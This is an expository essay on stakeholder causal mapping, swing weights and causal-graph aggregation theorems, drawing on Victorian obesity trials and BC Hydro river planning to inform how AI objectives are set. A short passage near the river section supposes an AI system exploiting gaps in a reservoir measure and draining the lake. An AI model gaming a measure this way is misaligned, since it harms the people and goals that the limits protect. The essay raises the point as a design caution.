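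One standard they discuss is anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same if any two participants swap maps. The two-level method doesn't meet this standard. In the pike study, a plain average of the groups gives each of the 31 fisheries managers more than four times as much weight as each of the 135 anglers. Greater accuracy may justify unequal weights for causal arrows, but it can't justify them for values.

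Suppose a school district asks 900 pupils, 50 teachers and 50 parents what an AI tutor should aim for. Most pupils want shorter study hours, while most teachers and parents want higher test scores. Giving each person one vote favours shorter hours, while taking the median of the three groups favours higher test scores. The pupils' shared preference may be what the district most needs to know, and a better pooling rule should not remove it as a bias.

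The result also depends on how people are divided into groups. In the pike example, splitting the anglers into boat and shore anglers, both at −0.8, would move the median from −0.5 to −0.65. A company consulting people about an AI system could divide them by country, occupation or how often they use it, and could get a different objective each time.

The district would do better to run two consultations. To learn what the tutor is likely to cause, it should recruit people who have seen different parts of the problem, such as pupils who have dropped out. If only one group drew an arrow, the district should investigate it before deleting it. To learn what the tutor should aim for, it should include everyone who has a claim to be heard, and decide and publish how much weight each group gets before it sees the answers.

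## Joint mapping in the Victorian childhood obesity trials

In the Australian state of Victoria, researchers and local health services have brought people together to draw one map of what makes local children gain weight, and then to act on it. In the fishery studies, people drew their maps separately and an analyst combined them. Two randomised trials, each in ten communities, tested the Victorian approach.

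### How the workshops ran

*Generating change through collective impact and systems science for childhood obesity prevention* (Bolton, Fraser and colleagues, 2022) describes the process in Southern Grampians, a rural shire of about 16,500 people that took part in the first trial. The process began in August 2015 with breakfast at a café, where a working group showed 15 community leaders new data on the weight of local children. The group had chosen leaders with enough authority to change what children eat and how they play, including councillors, health service managers and business owners. Fourteen of them signed up as "ambassadors".

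The first workshop was held two weeks later and lasted 90 minutes. Its question was "what drives children's health in Southern Grampians?" Participants sketched graphs of things that had changed over the years and might affect children's weight or result from it. The subject of each graph became a factor on a circle. Participants then named links between the factors, and a modeller drew these links on a screen everyone could see. This first map had 22 factors.

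Once a group has enough links, it can look for loops. *A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes* (Allender, Owen and colleagues, 2015) describes a pilot in the nearby town of Portland, where some participants called reinforcing loops "whirlpools". In one of them, as more children exercise, exercise seems more normal, which leads still more children to exercise.

At a second workshop, the Southern Grampians leaders corrected a tidied version of their map and expanded it to 53 factors. In October, 171 people came to a half-day forum open to anyone who lived or worked in the shire. They wrote on large printed copies of the map and added factors such as cooking skills and support for breastfeeding, which brought the total to 72.

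After hearing evidence on what had worked elsewhere, small groups at the forum proposed actions and ranked them by feasibility and likely impact. They ended up with 53, including a ban on sugary drinks at junior sports clubs, free water at public events and a ban on cars near school gates. People signed up for the ones they wanted to work on. A year later, community members counted 115 actions they had carried out, though they had changed or only partly completed some of the original 53.

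### Who settles a disagreement

Participants can challenge any factor or arrow while the group is drawing, but others make several important decisions before and after. The working group chooses whom to invite, and the opening question puts children's health at the centre of the map before anyone speaks.

Much of the editing happens between workshops. In Portland, the modeller and note-taker checked the first map against their notes. They marked their changes in a different colour and raised them at the next session, so participants had a fair chance to object. After that session, the research team debated the names of factors and the direction and sign of arrows until they agreed on what best reflected the participants' views.

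About 50 people then reviewed the Portland map. They put green labels on the parts they agreed with, yellow where they were unsure and red where they disagreed. Most of the criticism concerned sport and physical activity. People said the map left out the cliques and heavy drinking at sports clubs that made parents reluctant to let their children join. The labels recorded disagreement well, but the facilitator and note-taker still decided how to change the map in response.

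In Southern Grampians, the forum confirmed the map before moving on to actions. Most people there had never seen the map, which already had 53 factors. They could judge whether it looked broadly right, but hardly anyone can have checked every arrow.

Participants hardly needed to settle disagreements about what to do, because a town with enough volunteers can pursue dozens of actions at once. Someone who cared about breastfeeding could join the team working on it and leave sugary drinks to others, so nobody had to say how much more one goal mattered than another.

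### The first trial: WHO STOPS

The Whole of Systems Trial of Prevention Strategies for Childhood Obesity, or WHO STOPS, randomly assigned ten communities in south-west Victoria to start in 2015 or 2019. Its main measure was the BMI z-score, the number of standard deviations between a child's body mass index (weight divided by height squared) and the average for that age and sex.

*Four-Year Behavioral, Health-Related Quality of Life, and BMI Outcomes* (2021) reports that BMI z-scores and the share of overweight children fell between 2015 and 2017 in the communities that started first, then rose between 2017 and 2019. The statistical tests show that outcomes in these communities changed differently over time from those in the others, but they don't establish a lasting benefit. The later report on the second trial adds that even the early improvement was not significant compared with the control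 communities.

The researchers suspect that the improvement reversed because they gave the communities less support in the third and fourth years. That is plausible, but the trial could not test it because every community that started early lost support at about the same time.

Other results were better. Children in the communities that started first ate less takeaway food and reported a better quality of life than children in the control communities. Girls also drank more water, but boys ate more unhealthy snacks.

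### The second trial: RESPOND

RESPOND aimed to make communities less dependent on researchers by training local staff in ten areas of north-east Victoria to run the workshops themselves. The planned training was a two-day course and ten shorter sessions. Five areas started in 2019, and the other five were due to start in 2021.

The pandemic then put every area into lockdown for at least 134 days. The first five areas carried out only some of their plans, and the other five never started, so the researchers used them as controls. *Three-year behavioural, health-related quality of life, and body mass index outcomes* (Allender, Gaskin and colleagues, 2024) compared the 31 schools that took part in both 2019 and 2022.

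BMI z-scores changed by −0.10 relative to the controls (95% CI −0.30 to 0.11), and the share of overweight children changed by −5.4 percentage points (95% CI −13.6 to 2.7). Neither result was statistically significant, and the data are compatible with a large improvement, no effect or a slight worsening.

Allender and colleagues nonetheless conclude that RESPOND "had positive effects on BMIz". They argue that the trial was too small to judge by statistical significance alone and that several outcomes moved in the hoped-for direction. They had planned for about 9,000 measurements, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.13, but their main analysis had only 2,129. They are right that a non-significant result from such a small trial doesn't show that the programme failed, but it doesn't show that it worked either, so "inconclusive" would have been more accurate.

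The effect on quality of life was statistically significant, but it came almost entirely from boys. The largest difference was in their psychosocial health, which they rated on a 100-point scale:

| Boys' average psychosocial score | 2019 | 2022 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities with the programme | 67.9 | 70.5 | +2.6 |
| Control communities | 75.7 | 68.4 | −7.3 |

The two changes differ by 9.9 points for boys, compared with 0.4 for girls. Allender and colleagues believe the programme protected children during the lockdowns. However, boys in the control communities started almost eight points ahead, and by 2022 the two groups were about two points apart. If part of the early gap was due to chance, the gap would probably have shrunk even without the programme.

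### Why the trials don't isolate the map

Even a clear success would not have shown what the map contributed, because the communities also received data about their own children, training, regular meetings and dozens of new programmes. In Southern Grampians, the health service also paid for a full-time coordinator. To isolate the map's effect, a trial would have to give every community the same data, staff and planning meetings, and ask only half of them to draw a map.

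Many of the actions could also have come from a meeting without a causal diagram. Health workers could have thought of drinking fountains without mapping 72 factors, and the forum heard about proven strategies just before it made its proposals.

Jenkins, Lowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 11 people involved in Portland's first year for *Process evaluation of a whole-of-community systems approach to address childhood obesity*. The interviewees counted the mapping workshops among the most significant events, but complained that people rarely went back to the map afterwards. Drawing the map as a group may have helped mainly by giving people a common account of the problem and a reason to cooperate. If so, the accuracy of individual arrows would matter little in Portland, but it would matter a lot if an AI system took its objective from the map.

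### Do workshops change what people believe?

Systematic reviews have found little firm evidence that the method works. Li, Alharbi and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehensive application of a systems approach to obesity prevention*, searched for programmes that used systems thinking in design, delivery and evaluation. Only three qualified, including WHO STOPS and RESPOND, and the reviewers could not draw a conclusion about their effectiveness. Two of the reviewers had worked on the Victorian trials, so their caution is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method.

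Estrada-Magbanua, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Application of group model building in implementation research*, reviewed 72 studies from public health and health care. Twenty-three reported that the workshops had influenced a policy, an intervention or a community plan. Many also reported new insights, better communication or more consensus.

The reviewers looked for 14 outcomes, most of them from a list by Rouwette and colleagues, and counted an outcome whenever a paper reported it. They credited the Portland project with 13, including positive results from changes to the system. The missing outcome was confidence in the model. Such counts mostly reflect what the people who ran the workshops believed they had achieved.

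In a better test, participants would draw their own maps in private before the workshop, just after it and a year later. Researchers could then measure the distance between people's maps, as Aminpour's team did in the German cod fishery, to see whether the maps had become more similar. They would also need a comparison group that discussed the same problem without drawing a joint map.

A workshop could bring participants' views closer together by spreading a mistake, such as the pike anglers' emphasis on fishing pressure, so greater agreement would not show that the group had become more accurate.

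### Dominant voices and facilitators' choices

In *If this, then that, then what?* (2023), Browne and Nabavi warn that groups may fixate on an early idea or mistake silence for agreement. They recommend that people write down their own causal chains before the group draws anything.

In one exercise, 30 postgraduate students considered what would happen if employers introduced AI into the workplace. Each student wrote down a likely effect, then further consequences that would make things better, worse or about the same. They produced 131 of these chains in 45 minutes. Efficiency often appeared among the improvements and employment among the harms. The exercise generates a range of ideas for a group to discuss, but without a comparison group, it can't show whether the final map would be less biased.

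Differences in status can skew a group's decisions too. When Portland's steering group voted on a name for the project, members sided with their employers, so the larger organisations dominated. Practitioners elsewhere have tried to reduce such imbalances. *Using Group Model Building to Describe the System Driving Unhealthy Eating*, which covers workshops in the Caribbean, recommends no more than 15 people per mapping exercise. *Developing a Socioculturally Nuanced Systems Model of Childhood Obesity* reports that in Manhattan's Chinatown, people with ties to the neighbourhood led the workshop and sometimes used Chinese translations.

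Facilitators also influence the result, often without anyone noticing. Hovmand, Brennan and Chalise point out in *Whose Model is it Anyway?* that modellers often start a workshop with a "seed", a small piece of map for participants to extend. For childhood obesity, a grocery chain might start from falling demand for fresh food, while residents might start from children's rising weight. The two groups would probably end up with quite different maps.

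Modellers make further choices when they simplify a map or add equations to it. Hovmand and colleagues argue that the result is still the participants' model only if the participants understood and accepted those choices. They suggest negotiating in advance which decisions the modellers may make alone. This is sensible, though people who have never seen a simulation may find it hard to know what they are agreeing to.

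### Hidden dissent and missing people

A group can also agree because some of its members don't feel able to object. Deutsch, Frerichs and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory modeling for high complexity, multi-system issues*, argue that pressure for quick consensus tends to exclude people with little power. Their project was about alcohol and drug use during pregnancy among Indigenous women in the Northern Plains of the United States, where racism and past conflict made it hard to speak openly in a mixed group.

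They therefore held more than 20 short sessions, individually or in small groups, with over 90 people. The modelling team merged the maps and took simplified versions to small groups for criticism, with extra places for Indigenous people who had personal experience of the problems. Participants did not have to contradict someone more powerful in the same room, but the modellers had more merging to do and so had to make more decisions on other people's behalf.

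Jenkins's interviewees said that recruitment in Portland had aimed at the "middle class", that several marginalised groups were absent, and that the material was too difficult for some who came. The primary school pupils whose weight the trials measured also had no part in the Southern Grampians workshops, where adults designed the programme for them.

One practical reason to invite leaders is that they have the power to act on what a workshop finds. *Community Group Model Building as a Method for Engaging Participants* (Gerritsen, Harré and colleagues, 2020) describes workshops in a low-income suburb of Auckland, New Zealand, about why children were eating less fruit and fewer vegetables. The 17 participants included parents, students, teachers and food retailers. Only three attended the first follow-up meeting, and it led to no immediate action. The local organisers concluded that they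 should have involved people with the power to change things from the start. A workshop needs both those people and the ones who live with the problem, but they don't have to sit at the same table.

### When a map has no numbers

The plus and minus signs on a causal loop diagram are not enough when two effects oppose each other. In Portland, participants noticed that sports clubs keep fees low through fundraising. Lower fees let more children play, but clubs often raise the money by selling junk food or displaying fast-food advertising.

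As an invented example, suppose fundraising allows 20 more children to join a club of 100, and each burns an extra 600 kilocalories a week. If all 120 children eat 100 more kilocalories a week because of the food on sale, the two effects cancel out. If they eat 200 more, fundraising does more harm than good, but the map would look the same in both cases.

Large maps are also hard to turn into simulations. Crielaard, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the value Australian community leaders see in a system dynamics model*, avoided this problem by fitting a small existing model from Amsterdam to WHO STOPS data on 1,085 children. In the simulation, unhealthy social norms made programmes aimed at individual behaviour about 35% less effective.

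That number depends on the model's assumptions, one of which is that a group's median BMI determines half of what its members regard as normal. Eleven community leaders thought the model could be a useful addition, but it did not simulate the maps their communities had drawn. It omits sports fees and junk food sales, for instance.

### A workshop for an AI objective

Martin and colleagues' proposal for machine learning relies on community-based system dynamics, the same approach that RESPOND taught to local staff. The Victorian trials suggest that people will come to such workshops, produce a map that most of them accept, and volunteer to act on it. If much of the benefit comes from meeting each other, participants would lose that benefit if software drafted the map for them.

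Suppose the state wants an AI system to divide a budget among local health programmes and chooses participation in sport as a proxy for children's health, because it seems reasonable and is easy to count. The Portland map shows that the system might then favour clubs that sell junk food to keep their fees low. Workshop participants could discover this before anyone builds the system, but someone would still have to collect data on the size of both effects.

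The Victorian workshops offer less help with conflicting goals, since participants could each work on the action they preferred, but an AI system with a fixed budget has to trade one outcome against another. By 2019, the WHO STOPS communities had a better quality of life but had lost their earlier progress on weight. A system scored on BMI might have cut the programme, and one scored on quality of life might have expanded it. The workshop would need an extra step in which participants say how much of one outcome they would give up for another. They should answer privately and before they know which programmes would gain from their answers.

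The organisers should first ask everyone for a private map, hold separate sessions for families and officials, and keep a public list of every arrow that someone disputed or a modeller changed. If a disputed arrow would change which objective the group chooses, the organisers should look for evidence on it before the system is used.

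## River planning in British Columbia and the separation of facts from values

Dam operators, unlike the Victorian communities, have to choose between goals, because water released for salmon often can't also generate electricity. In British Columbia, Canada, the publicly owned utility BC Hydro spent more than a decade working out new operating rules for its dams with residents, First Nations (Indigenous peoples), government agencies and environmental groups. The committees used *structured decision making*, a method in which people work out what each option would do before discussing which one they prefer.

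### Twenty-three plans, one without agreement

Most of the dams were older than modern environmental law, and BC Hydro ran them mainly for power and flood control. In 1991 the federal fisheries department charged the utility with destroying fish habitat, and other disputes followed. A committee on the Alouette River then resolved several highly controversial questions about environmental and flood risks through negotiation, as McDaniels, Gregory and Fields (1999) describe in *Democratizing Risk Management*. The province extended the approach to BC Hydro's other dams.

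*Water for Power, Water for Nature* (Mattison, Nowlan and colleagues, 2014) reports that the programme produced 23 plans and that the committees reached consensus on 22 of them. Mattison was the provincial official who approved the plans, and one of his co-authors sat on a committee, so they are not neutral judges of the programme's success.

A committee could reach consensus even if some members were unhappy with the result. In summer, the Coquitlam River didn't have enough water to support salmon, supply Vancouver's taps and generate cheap power. At one 12-hour meeting, more than one member blocked every option under consideration. The committee and its technical groups met over 70 times before agreeing, with some reservations, to test an option called "Share the Pain".

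The exception was the Cheakamus River, where 16 members split evenly after 25 meetings. Eight wanted higher flows and more years of monitoring. The other eight, including BC Hydro and the federal fisheries department, trusted the computer model and favoured lower flows. Commercial rafters, who had joined late, also refused to endorse the plan. BC Hydro submitted the lower-flow plan, which Mattison and colleagues call the majority view even though they report an even split. After public hearings, the province raised the summer flows for rafting and, at the request of the Squamish Nation, brought the first review forward from 20 years to five.

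Mattison and colleagues give the method much of the credit for the 22 agreements, but other conditions also helped. The province compensated BC Hydro for lost electricity by refunding part of its licence fees, up to $50 million a year across the programme, so the utility could afford to make concessions. Some plans benefited both sides; *Balancing Water Use* (Conlin and Fields, 2004), for example, lists increased generation at four plants. The province also excluded the hardest subject, the damage from building the dams, from the agenda.

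The rules also encouraged agreement. Under the province's *Water Use Plan Guidelines*, BC Hydro proposed the operating regime if a committee could not agree, so a member who blocked a tolerable compromise risked getting something worse. BC Hydro did have to publish the disagreements and the reasons for them. There was no comparison group of committees that used another method, so nobody can say how many of the agreements resulted from structured decision making.

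### From ends to a table of consequences

The method builds on the work of the decision analyst Ralph Keeney, who argued that people should work out what they value before they compare options. A resident who demands a higher minimum flow may want it only as a means to more salmon. The committee can then look for other ways to help salmon, such as adding spawning gravel. At several dams, building work of this kind improved habitat and cost much less than the electricity that would have been lost to a higher flow.

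The committee next draws a diagram of how the flow affects each goal and chooses a way to measure each goal. Water Power Magazine gives an example from Elsie Lake Reservoir, where the measure for recreation was the number of days between 24 May and 15 October on which the water level was between 327.5 and 329.5 metres.

Technical staff then estimate how every option would score on every measure and put the results in a *consequence table*. The Cheakamus committee compared 25 options this way. In an invented example with three options and two ends, the table might look like this:

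| Option | Salmon habitat | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 km | $10m |
| B | 10 km | $2m |
| C | 30 km | $5m |

The table contains only predictions, so two people with opposite priorities should be able to agree on it. If they can't, they have found a factual dispute to investigate.

### Swing weights

To choose between the options, each person has to say how much the differences in the table matter. One way is to assign *swing weights*, which measure the importance of moving from the worst value in a column to the best. Dana and Eli each imagine an option that has the worst value in both columns, with 10 km of habitat for $10m. Dana would first improve the habitat to 40 km, so she gives that swing 100 points. She gives the other swing, from $10m down to $2m, 43 points. Dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.7 for habitat and 0.3 for cost. Eli's weights are 0.3 for habitat and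 0.7 for cost.

The analyst rescales each column so that the worst value scores 0 and the best scores 1. Option C scores (30 − 10)/(40 − 10) = 0.67 on habitat and (10 − 5)/(10 − 2) = 0.63 on cost. Multiplying these scores by the weights and adding them up gives each person's overall score:

| Option | Dana (habitat 0.7, cost 0.3) | Eli (habitat 0.3, cost 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 |
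| C | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| C, if it yields only 15 km | 0.30 | 0.49 |

Both people rate C almost as highly as their own favourite. If C would create only 15 km of habitat instead of 30, both would rate it far below their favourite, even though their values haven't changed. The compromise therefore depended on a causal claim about how much habitat the flow would create.

The example also shows how precisely the committee needs to estimate C's yield. C has the highest average score as long as it yields more than about 21 km, so biologists don't need to settle whether it yields 28 or 35 km. If they disagree about whether it yields 15 or 30 km, a study is worthwhile because the threshold lies between those estimates.

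Asking about swings is better than asking whether salmon matter more than money, because the latter doesn't specify how many salmon or how much money. Dana's weights imply that another kilometre of habitat is worth about $620,000, and Eli's imply about $110,000. Each can then decide whether their figure is what they meant.

However, the weights make sense only for the options in the table. Suppose someone adds option D, which provides 40 km for $18m and is plainly worse than A. The cost column now runs from $2m to $18m, so C's cost score rises from 0.63 to 0.81. If Eli keeps his old weights, his score for C rises to 0.77, and C replaces B, which stays at 0.70, as his favourite. To express the same values, he would have to raise his weight on cost to about 0.82, and few people would know to do that unless an analyst asked them for their weights again.

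### Turning a causal dispute into a trial

The best-documented factual dispute concerned the Lower Bridge River, where a dam had left about four kilometres of riverbed dry. Everyone accepted a simple causal map in which the number of young fish depends on how much of the riverbed is under water and how good the habitat is. They also agreed that releasing more water would cover more of the riverbed, but disagreed about whether the faster, colder flow would worsen the habitat enough to reduce fish numbers.

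*Using Expert Judgment and Stakeholder Values to Evaluate Adaptive Management Options* (Failing, Horn and Higgins, 2004) describes how the committee turned the two positions into hypotheses, "high good" and "low good". Two biologists, one from the fisheries department and one from BC Hydro, estimated the total weight of young salmon and trout at each flow, assuming each hypothesis in turn was true. They gave a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. They also estimated how likely each hypothesis was and how likely a trial was to identify the right one. The committee's job was to decide whether the possible gains were worth the cost.

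A trial is useful only if its result could change the decision, which depends on how sure people are already. Suppose they think "low good" is 60% likely and the trial has an 80% chance of identifying the right hypothesis. By Bayes' rule, a result in favour of "high good" would raise its probability from 40% to

(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 73%,

enough to change most people's choice of flow. If they had started out 90% sure of "low good", the same result would raise "high good" only to 31%. They would probably stick with the low flow whatever the trial showed, so they could save the money.

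On the Bridge River, the estimates favoured testing several flows and keeping the best one over choosing a fixed flow at the start. Among the fixed flows, 1 cubic metre per second (m³/s) was the cheapest and had the highest expected weight of fish, with a 90% range of 500 to 1,200 kg. Testing would raise that range to 800 to 1,400 kg. The committee changed the design to guarantee a test of 1 m³/s and postponed an expensive test of 9 m³/s, which cut the programme's expected cost from $4.9 million to $3.5 million.

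Every stakeholder preferred the trial to a fixed flow. A trial is easier to agree on than a permanent rule because neither side has to concede yet, though it may only postpone a conflict over values. Failing and colleagues acknowledge that relying on two experts who had worked closely together may have understated the uncertainty.

### What the trials found

In the Bridge River trial, BC Hydro released 3 m³/s for 11 years and 6 m³/s for five. Starting in 2016, equipment problems forced it to release far more water for three years, which the biologists monitoring the river treated as an extra test. By 2021 they had concluded that the result was closer to "low good". Fish quickly moved into the stretch that had been dry, but further increases in flow brought little benefit, and the highest flows reduced their numbers. BC Hydro never tested 1 m³/s, although the committee had redesigned the trial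 to include that flow.

The trial also had effects that neither hypothesis had predicted. The number of young Chinook salmon fell even at 3 m³/s, probably because warmer water in autumn and winter made them emerge too early. Total numbers of young fish did not recover in the three years after the highest flows ended. Because a trial can change the system it tests, a committee should ask in advance whether it could undo any damage.

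Results from the other rivers are mixed. Mattison and colleagues cite a 2004 review of seven plans, which found that the chosen flows were usually better for fish than the old ones, though not always the best. *Lower Coquitlam River Productivity Monitoring Program Summary (2000-2019)* (Schick, MacNair and colleagues, 2020) compared two flow regimes on the Coquitlam, where salmon counts improved, but habitat restoration there makes it harder to credit the flow alone. On the Cheakamus, rainbow trout had not clearly increased by 2014, but a train derailment in 2005 had spilled 40,000 litres of caustic soda into the river, which made the results harder to interpret. Several rivers also lacked good data from before the first change in flow.

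The plans included dates for review, but the reviews have been slow. The Coquitlam plan took effect in 2005, and BC Hydro's *Coquitlam-Buntzen WUPOR-AFA Update* (2026) describes a new committee that hopes to agree on recommendations by mid-to-late 2027.

### Values that resist trade-off

Swing weighting assumes that a person would accept less of one thing for enough of another. Some people reject that assumption for particular places or rights. Slides in BC Hydro's *Coquitlam-Buntzen Water Use Plan Order Review & Fisheries Act Authorization Renewal* (2025) describe Coquitlam Lake as a sacred and living part of the culture of the Kwikwetlem First Nation. They also list the plan's nine objectives, with archaeology, culture and history as a single entry alongside hydroelectricity and industry. A Kwikwetlem member who refused to weight that entry against cheaper power might understand the question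 but deny that anyone is entitled to offer the trade.

Legal rights create a similar problem because they are supposed to hold even when many other people would gain from ignoring them. Canada's constitution protects Aboriginal rights, so the province consulted First Nations separately, government to government, and left their claims over past damage to direct negotiation. The St'át'imc, whose territory includes the Bridge River, attended some of the committee's meetings as observers and had their own series of talks. The plan was then delayed for eight years, largely by the wait for a settlement between the St'át'imc, the province and BC Hydro.

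A committee can handle some of these values by making them limits that every option must respect and weighing only the options that remain. No one then has to say how much a sacred place is worth. But limits can conflict, and whoever chooses them decides whose values are protected. Limits on how a dam operates also don't address an objection to the dam itself. The current Coquitlam review again excludes changes to existing infrastructure and revenue sharing.

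### Where facts and values mix

The Cheakamus committee split over whether its measure of fish habitat was adequate, a question of both fact and values. Half of the members thought it was not, because it did not properly count some artificial side channels. Even perfect predictions of the measure would not have resolved this. They raised the objection after the committee had spent years comparing options on that measure.

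The Bridge River measure had a similar weakness. It used the total weight of young salmon and trout to represent the health of the whole river, and the stakeholders had reviewed it before the biologists made their estimates. But a kilogram of trout adds as much to the total as a kilogram of Chinook, so the total can stay level while the Chinook decline. Whether that matters depends on what people want from the river, and Chinook are particularly important to local First Nations.

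People may also have no firm value to report until they see a real choice. Early in the Bridge River process, the analysts asked how much extra fish would justify the cost of a higher flow. The answers implied that a kilogram of fish was worth from $90 to $35,000, and most people found the question meaningless or mildly offensive. Yet when the same stakeholders saw that the 9 m³/s flow would cost about $1,400 per kilogram, they unanimously rejected it. Failing and colleagues concluded that the abstract question lacked context, and they did not use the answers. They had also decided against combining everything in a single formula because they thought it would be unwieldy and hard for stakeholders to follow.

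The separation is still useful. Before the biologists gave their estimates, regulators had insisted on test flows of at least 3 m³/s, and some people imagined that high flows would produce ten times as many fish. The estimates ruled out such an increase, and people moved from defending positions to comparing results. But a group can't leave the facts to experts and the values to the public, because choosing what to measure involves both facts and values. It is also mathematically possible for a procedure that combines beliefs and values separately to reject an option that everyone prefers.

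### What an AI developer could copy

Most of the early steps would work for subjects other than rivers. A developer could ask stakeholders for their ends, map how the system's behaviour might affect each one, and let them challenge the measures before building anything. It could keep predictions separate from votes and test disputed causal claims in a small trial with agreed conditions for stopping. To choose between three finished versions of a system, it could use a consequence table and swing weights almost unchanged.

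Weights are much less reliable as a standing objective for a system that finds its own options. Suppose BC Hydro gave Dana's weights to an AI system that schedules water releases. The system might find a schedule that creates 60 km of habitat for $30m, which is outside the range she considered. Applying her implied price of $620,000 per kilometre would assume that she values the sixtieth kilometre as much as the eleventh. Asking her for a general price instead would repeat the question that failed on the Bridge River. The system should take any option outside the original range back to the people who gave the weights.

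The river committees largely avoided this problem because their plans set limits, such as minimum flows, reservoir levels and how fast a flow could change, rather than telling BC Hydro to maximise a weighted score. The utility could generate what power it liked within those limits. An AI system could work the same way, but it might exploit gaps in the limits more thoroughly than a human operator would. The Elsie Lake measure, for instance, treats a day when the water is 10 centimetres too low the same as a day when the reservoir is empty. Once the level was bound to fall below the range, a system scored on that measure would have no reason to stop draining the lake. Stakeholders should see the strategies the software finds before they approve the limits.

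*Shared vision planning*, a method the US Army Corps of Engineers helped develop, makes it easier to explore new options. Stakeholders and technical staff build a computer model of a river together and use it to try out operating rules, so participants can examine the model's assumptions and propose options that were not on the original list. But a shared model doesn't guarantee agreement. Alabama, Florida and Georgia used the approach for their shared rivers in the 1990s, then fought over the water in court for years.

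All of these methods take time. The Bridge River committee had 13 members and met 13 times, and its fisheries group met another 12. Gregory (2017) warns that including more people can become an excuse for replacing informed discussion with many shallow responses. A quick survey, which a company with millions of users might prefer, could have this problem. The company could instead ask a small, varied committee to work through the consequences and then put two or three well-explained options to everyone else.

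## Famine experts and the limits of combining causal maps

The people planning for the Bridge River accepted the same causal map and disagreed about one effect in it. Disagreement is harder to resolve when experts draw different maps, because someone has to choose a map before anyone can fill in the numbers. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) studies this problem with a made-up example of an aid agency that wants to predict famine in a region.

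The agency's three experts agree that the relevant factors are rainfall, crop yields, political conflict and famine. They also agree that rainfall affects crops and that crops affect famine, but they disagree about conflict. One thinks it causes famine directly, another thinks it does so only by damaging crops, and the third thinks it does both.

The agency could hold a majority vote on each arrow. That works well here, because the arrows from conflict to famine and from conflict to crops get two votes each, and the result is the map of the expert who believes in both. The same procedure can fail with other experts.

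### A circle that nobody drew

Suppose the agency consults three experts with these views:

| Arrow | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall → crops | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| Crops → famine | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Famine → conflict | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Conflict → crops | no | yes | yes | 2 |

None of the three maps contains a loop. But every arrow in the table has a majority, so the combined map contains the loop crops → famine → conflict → crops. Bradley and colleagues work with directed acyclic graphs, which don't allow loops. An analyst using such a graph calculates the probability of each factor from the probabilities of its causes. In a loop, no factor's probability can be calculated first, because each depends on another factor in the loop.

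Changing the number of votes an arrow needs doesn't help much. If one vote is enough, the map still contains the circle. If an arrow needs all three votes, the only one left is from rainfall to crops, so the agency's map for predicting famine shows no causes of famine.

### The theorem

Bradley and colleagues prove that the trouble isn't specific to majority voting. Write A cᵢ B if person i thinks that A directly affects B, and A c B if the combined map has that arrow. An aggregation rule F turns n people's maps into one: c = F(c₁, …, cₙ). They consider four conditions that such a rule might meet:

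- *Universal domain:* F gives a result for every possible list of loop-free maps.
- *Acyclicity:* the combined map never contains a circle A₁ c A₂, A₂ c A₃, …, Aⱼ c A₁.
- *Unbiasedness:* whether A c B holds depends only on who thinks that A affects B (independence), and if everyone changed their mind about that arrow, the result would change too (neutrality). In symbols, if A cᵢ B holds exactly when A cᵢ′ B does not, for every i, then A c B holds exactly when A c′ B does not.
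- *Non-dictatorship:* there is no person i whose map is always the result, so that c = cᵢ whatever the others think.

If there are three or more factors, no rule meets all four conditions.

A group is *decisive* for an arrow if the arrow enters the combined map when all of the group's members, and no one else, draw it. Neutrality implies that if a group is not decisive, the group made up of everyone outside it is.

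If three arrows would form a circle, then any three decisive groups, one for each arrow, must have a member in common. Otherwise, everyone could leave out at least one of the arrows, so that nobody's map had a circle, and all three arrows would still enter the combined map. This happened to the aid agency, where any two of the three experts are decisive under majority rule and no expert belongs to all three pairs.

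A group that is decisive for one arrow is therefore decisive for every arrow. Otherwise, some circle would contain an arrow for which the group is decisive, followed by an arrow for which the people outside the group are decisive, and those two groups have no member in common.

The overlap of two decisive groups must also be decisive. If it weren't, everyone outside the overlap would form a decisive group, and all three groups would have no member in common.

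Finally, for each person, either that person alone is decisive or everyone else together is. Suppose "everyone else" were decisive for every person. Then the overlap of all those groups would also be decisive. But that overlap is empty, so the combined map would include arrows that nobody drew, and these would form circles. Some person must therefore be decisive alone. No group can outvote this person, because its overlap with them would also be empty, so this person is the dictator.

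The argument fails with only two factors, because the only possible circle has two arrows and any two majorities share at least one person. In *The impossibility of unbiased judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2010) had already proved a more general result about yes-or-no judgments on many kinds of logically connected questions. Both theorems are related to Kenneth Arrow's result that no reasonable voting rule can always turn individual rankings into a consistent group ranking.

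### Ways out, and what they cost

The agency can get a loop-free map if it gives up one of the conditions. The mildest option is to exclude some combinations of opinions. If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and that only earlier events can cause later ones, the map can't contain a loop, no matter how few votes it takes to include an arrow. But if they agreed that harvests come before conflict and conflict before famine, Experts 1 and 2 would have to withdraw the arrow from famine to conflict, which they might reasonably refuse to do.

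Majority voting is also safe if the experts can be arranged in a line so that, for every arrow, all its supporters are on one side of its opponents. The majority map is then always the same as the middle expert's map. The agency's original experts can be arranged this way, with the one who believes in both effects of conflict in the middle. The experts in the circular case cannot, because three of them are each the lone opponent of a disputed arrow and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends.

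A *supermajority* rule gives up neutrality by demanding more votes to include an arrow than to leave it out. How many votes does it take to rule out circles? Suppose there are n people and m factors, and an arrow needs k votes. A circle has at most m arrows, and at most n − k people left out each one. So at most m(n − k) people left out any of them. If that number is smaller than n, at least one person must have drawn the whole circle, which is impossible because everyone's map is loop-free. The rule is therefore safe if m(n − k) < n, which rearranges to

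k > n(m − 1)/m.

With 12 people and 4 factors, k must be greater than 9, so an arrow needs 10 votes. If nine were enough, the combined map could still contain a circle of four arrows, because the 12 people could split into four groups of three that each leave out a different arrow, giving every arrow nine votes. With 27 people and 27 factors, the numbers of maps and merged factors in the flounder study, k must be greater than 26. An arrow then needs all 27 votes, so one person forgetting it would remove it from the combined map.

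Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Causal Discovery via Directed Acyclic Graph Aggregation*, reach the same threshold for graphs that algorithms have inferred from data. They show that a lower threshold is enough if something else rules out long circles. For example, if no circle could have more than three arrows, the 12 people would need only nine votes.

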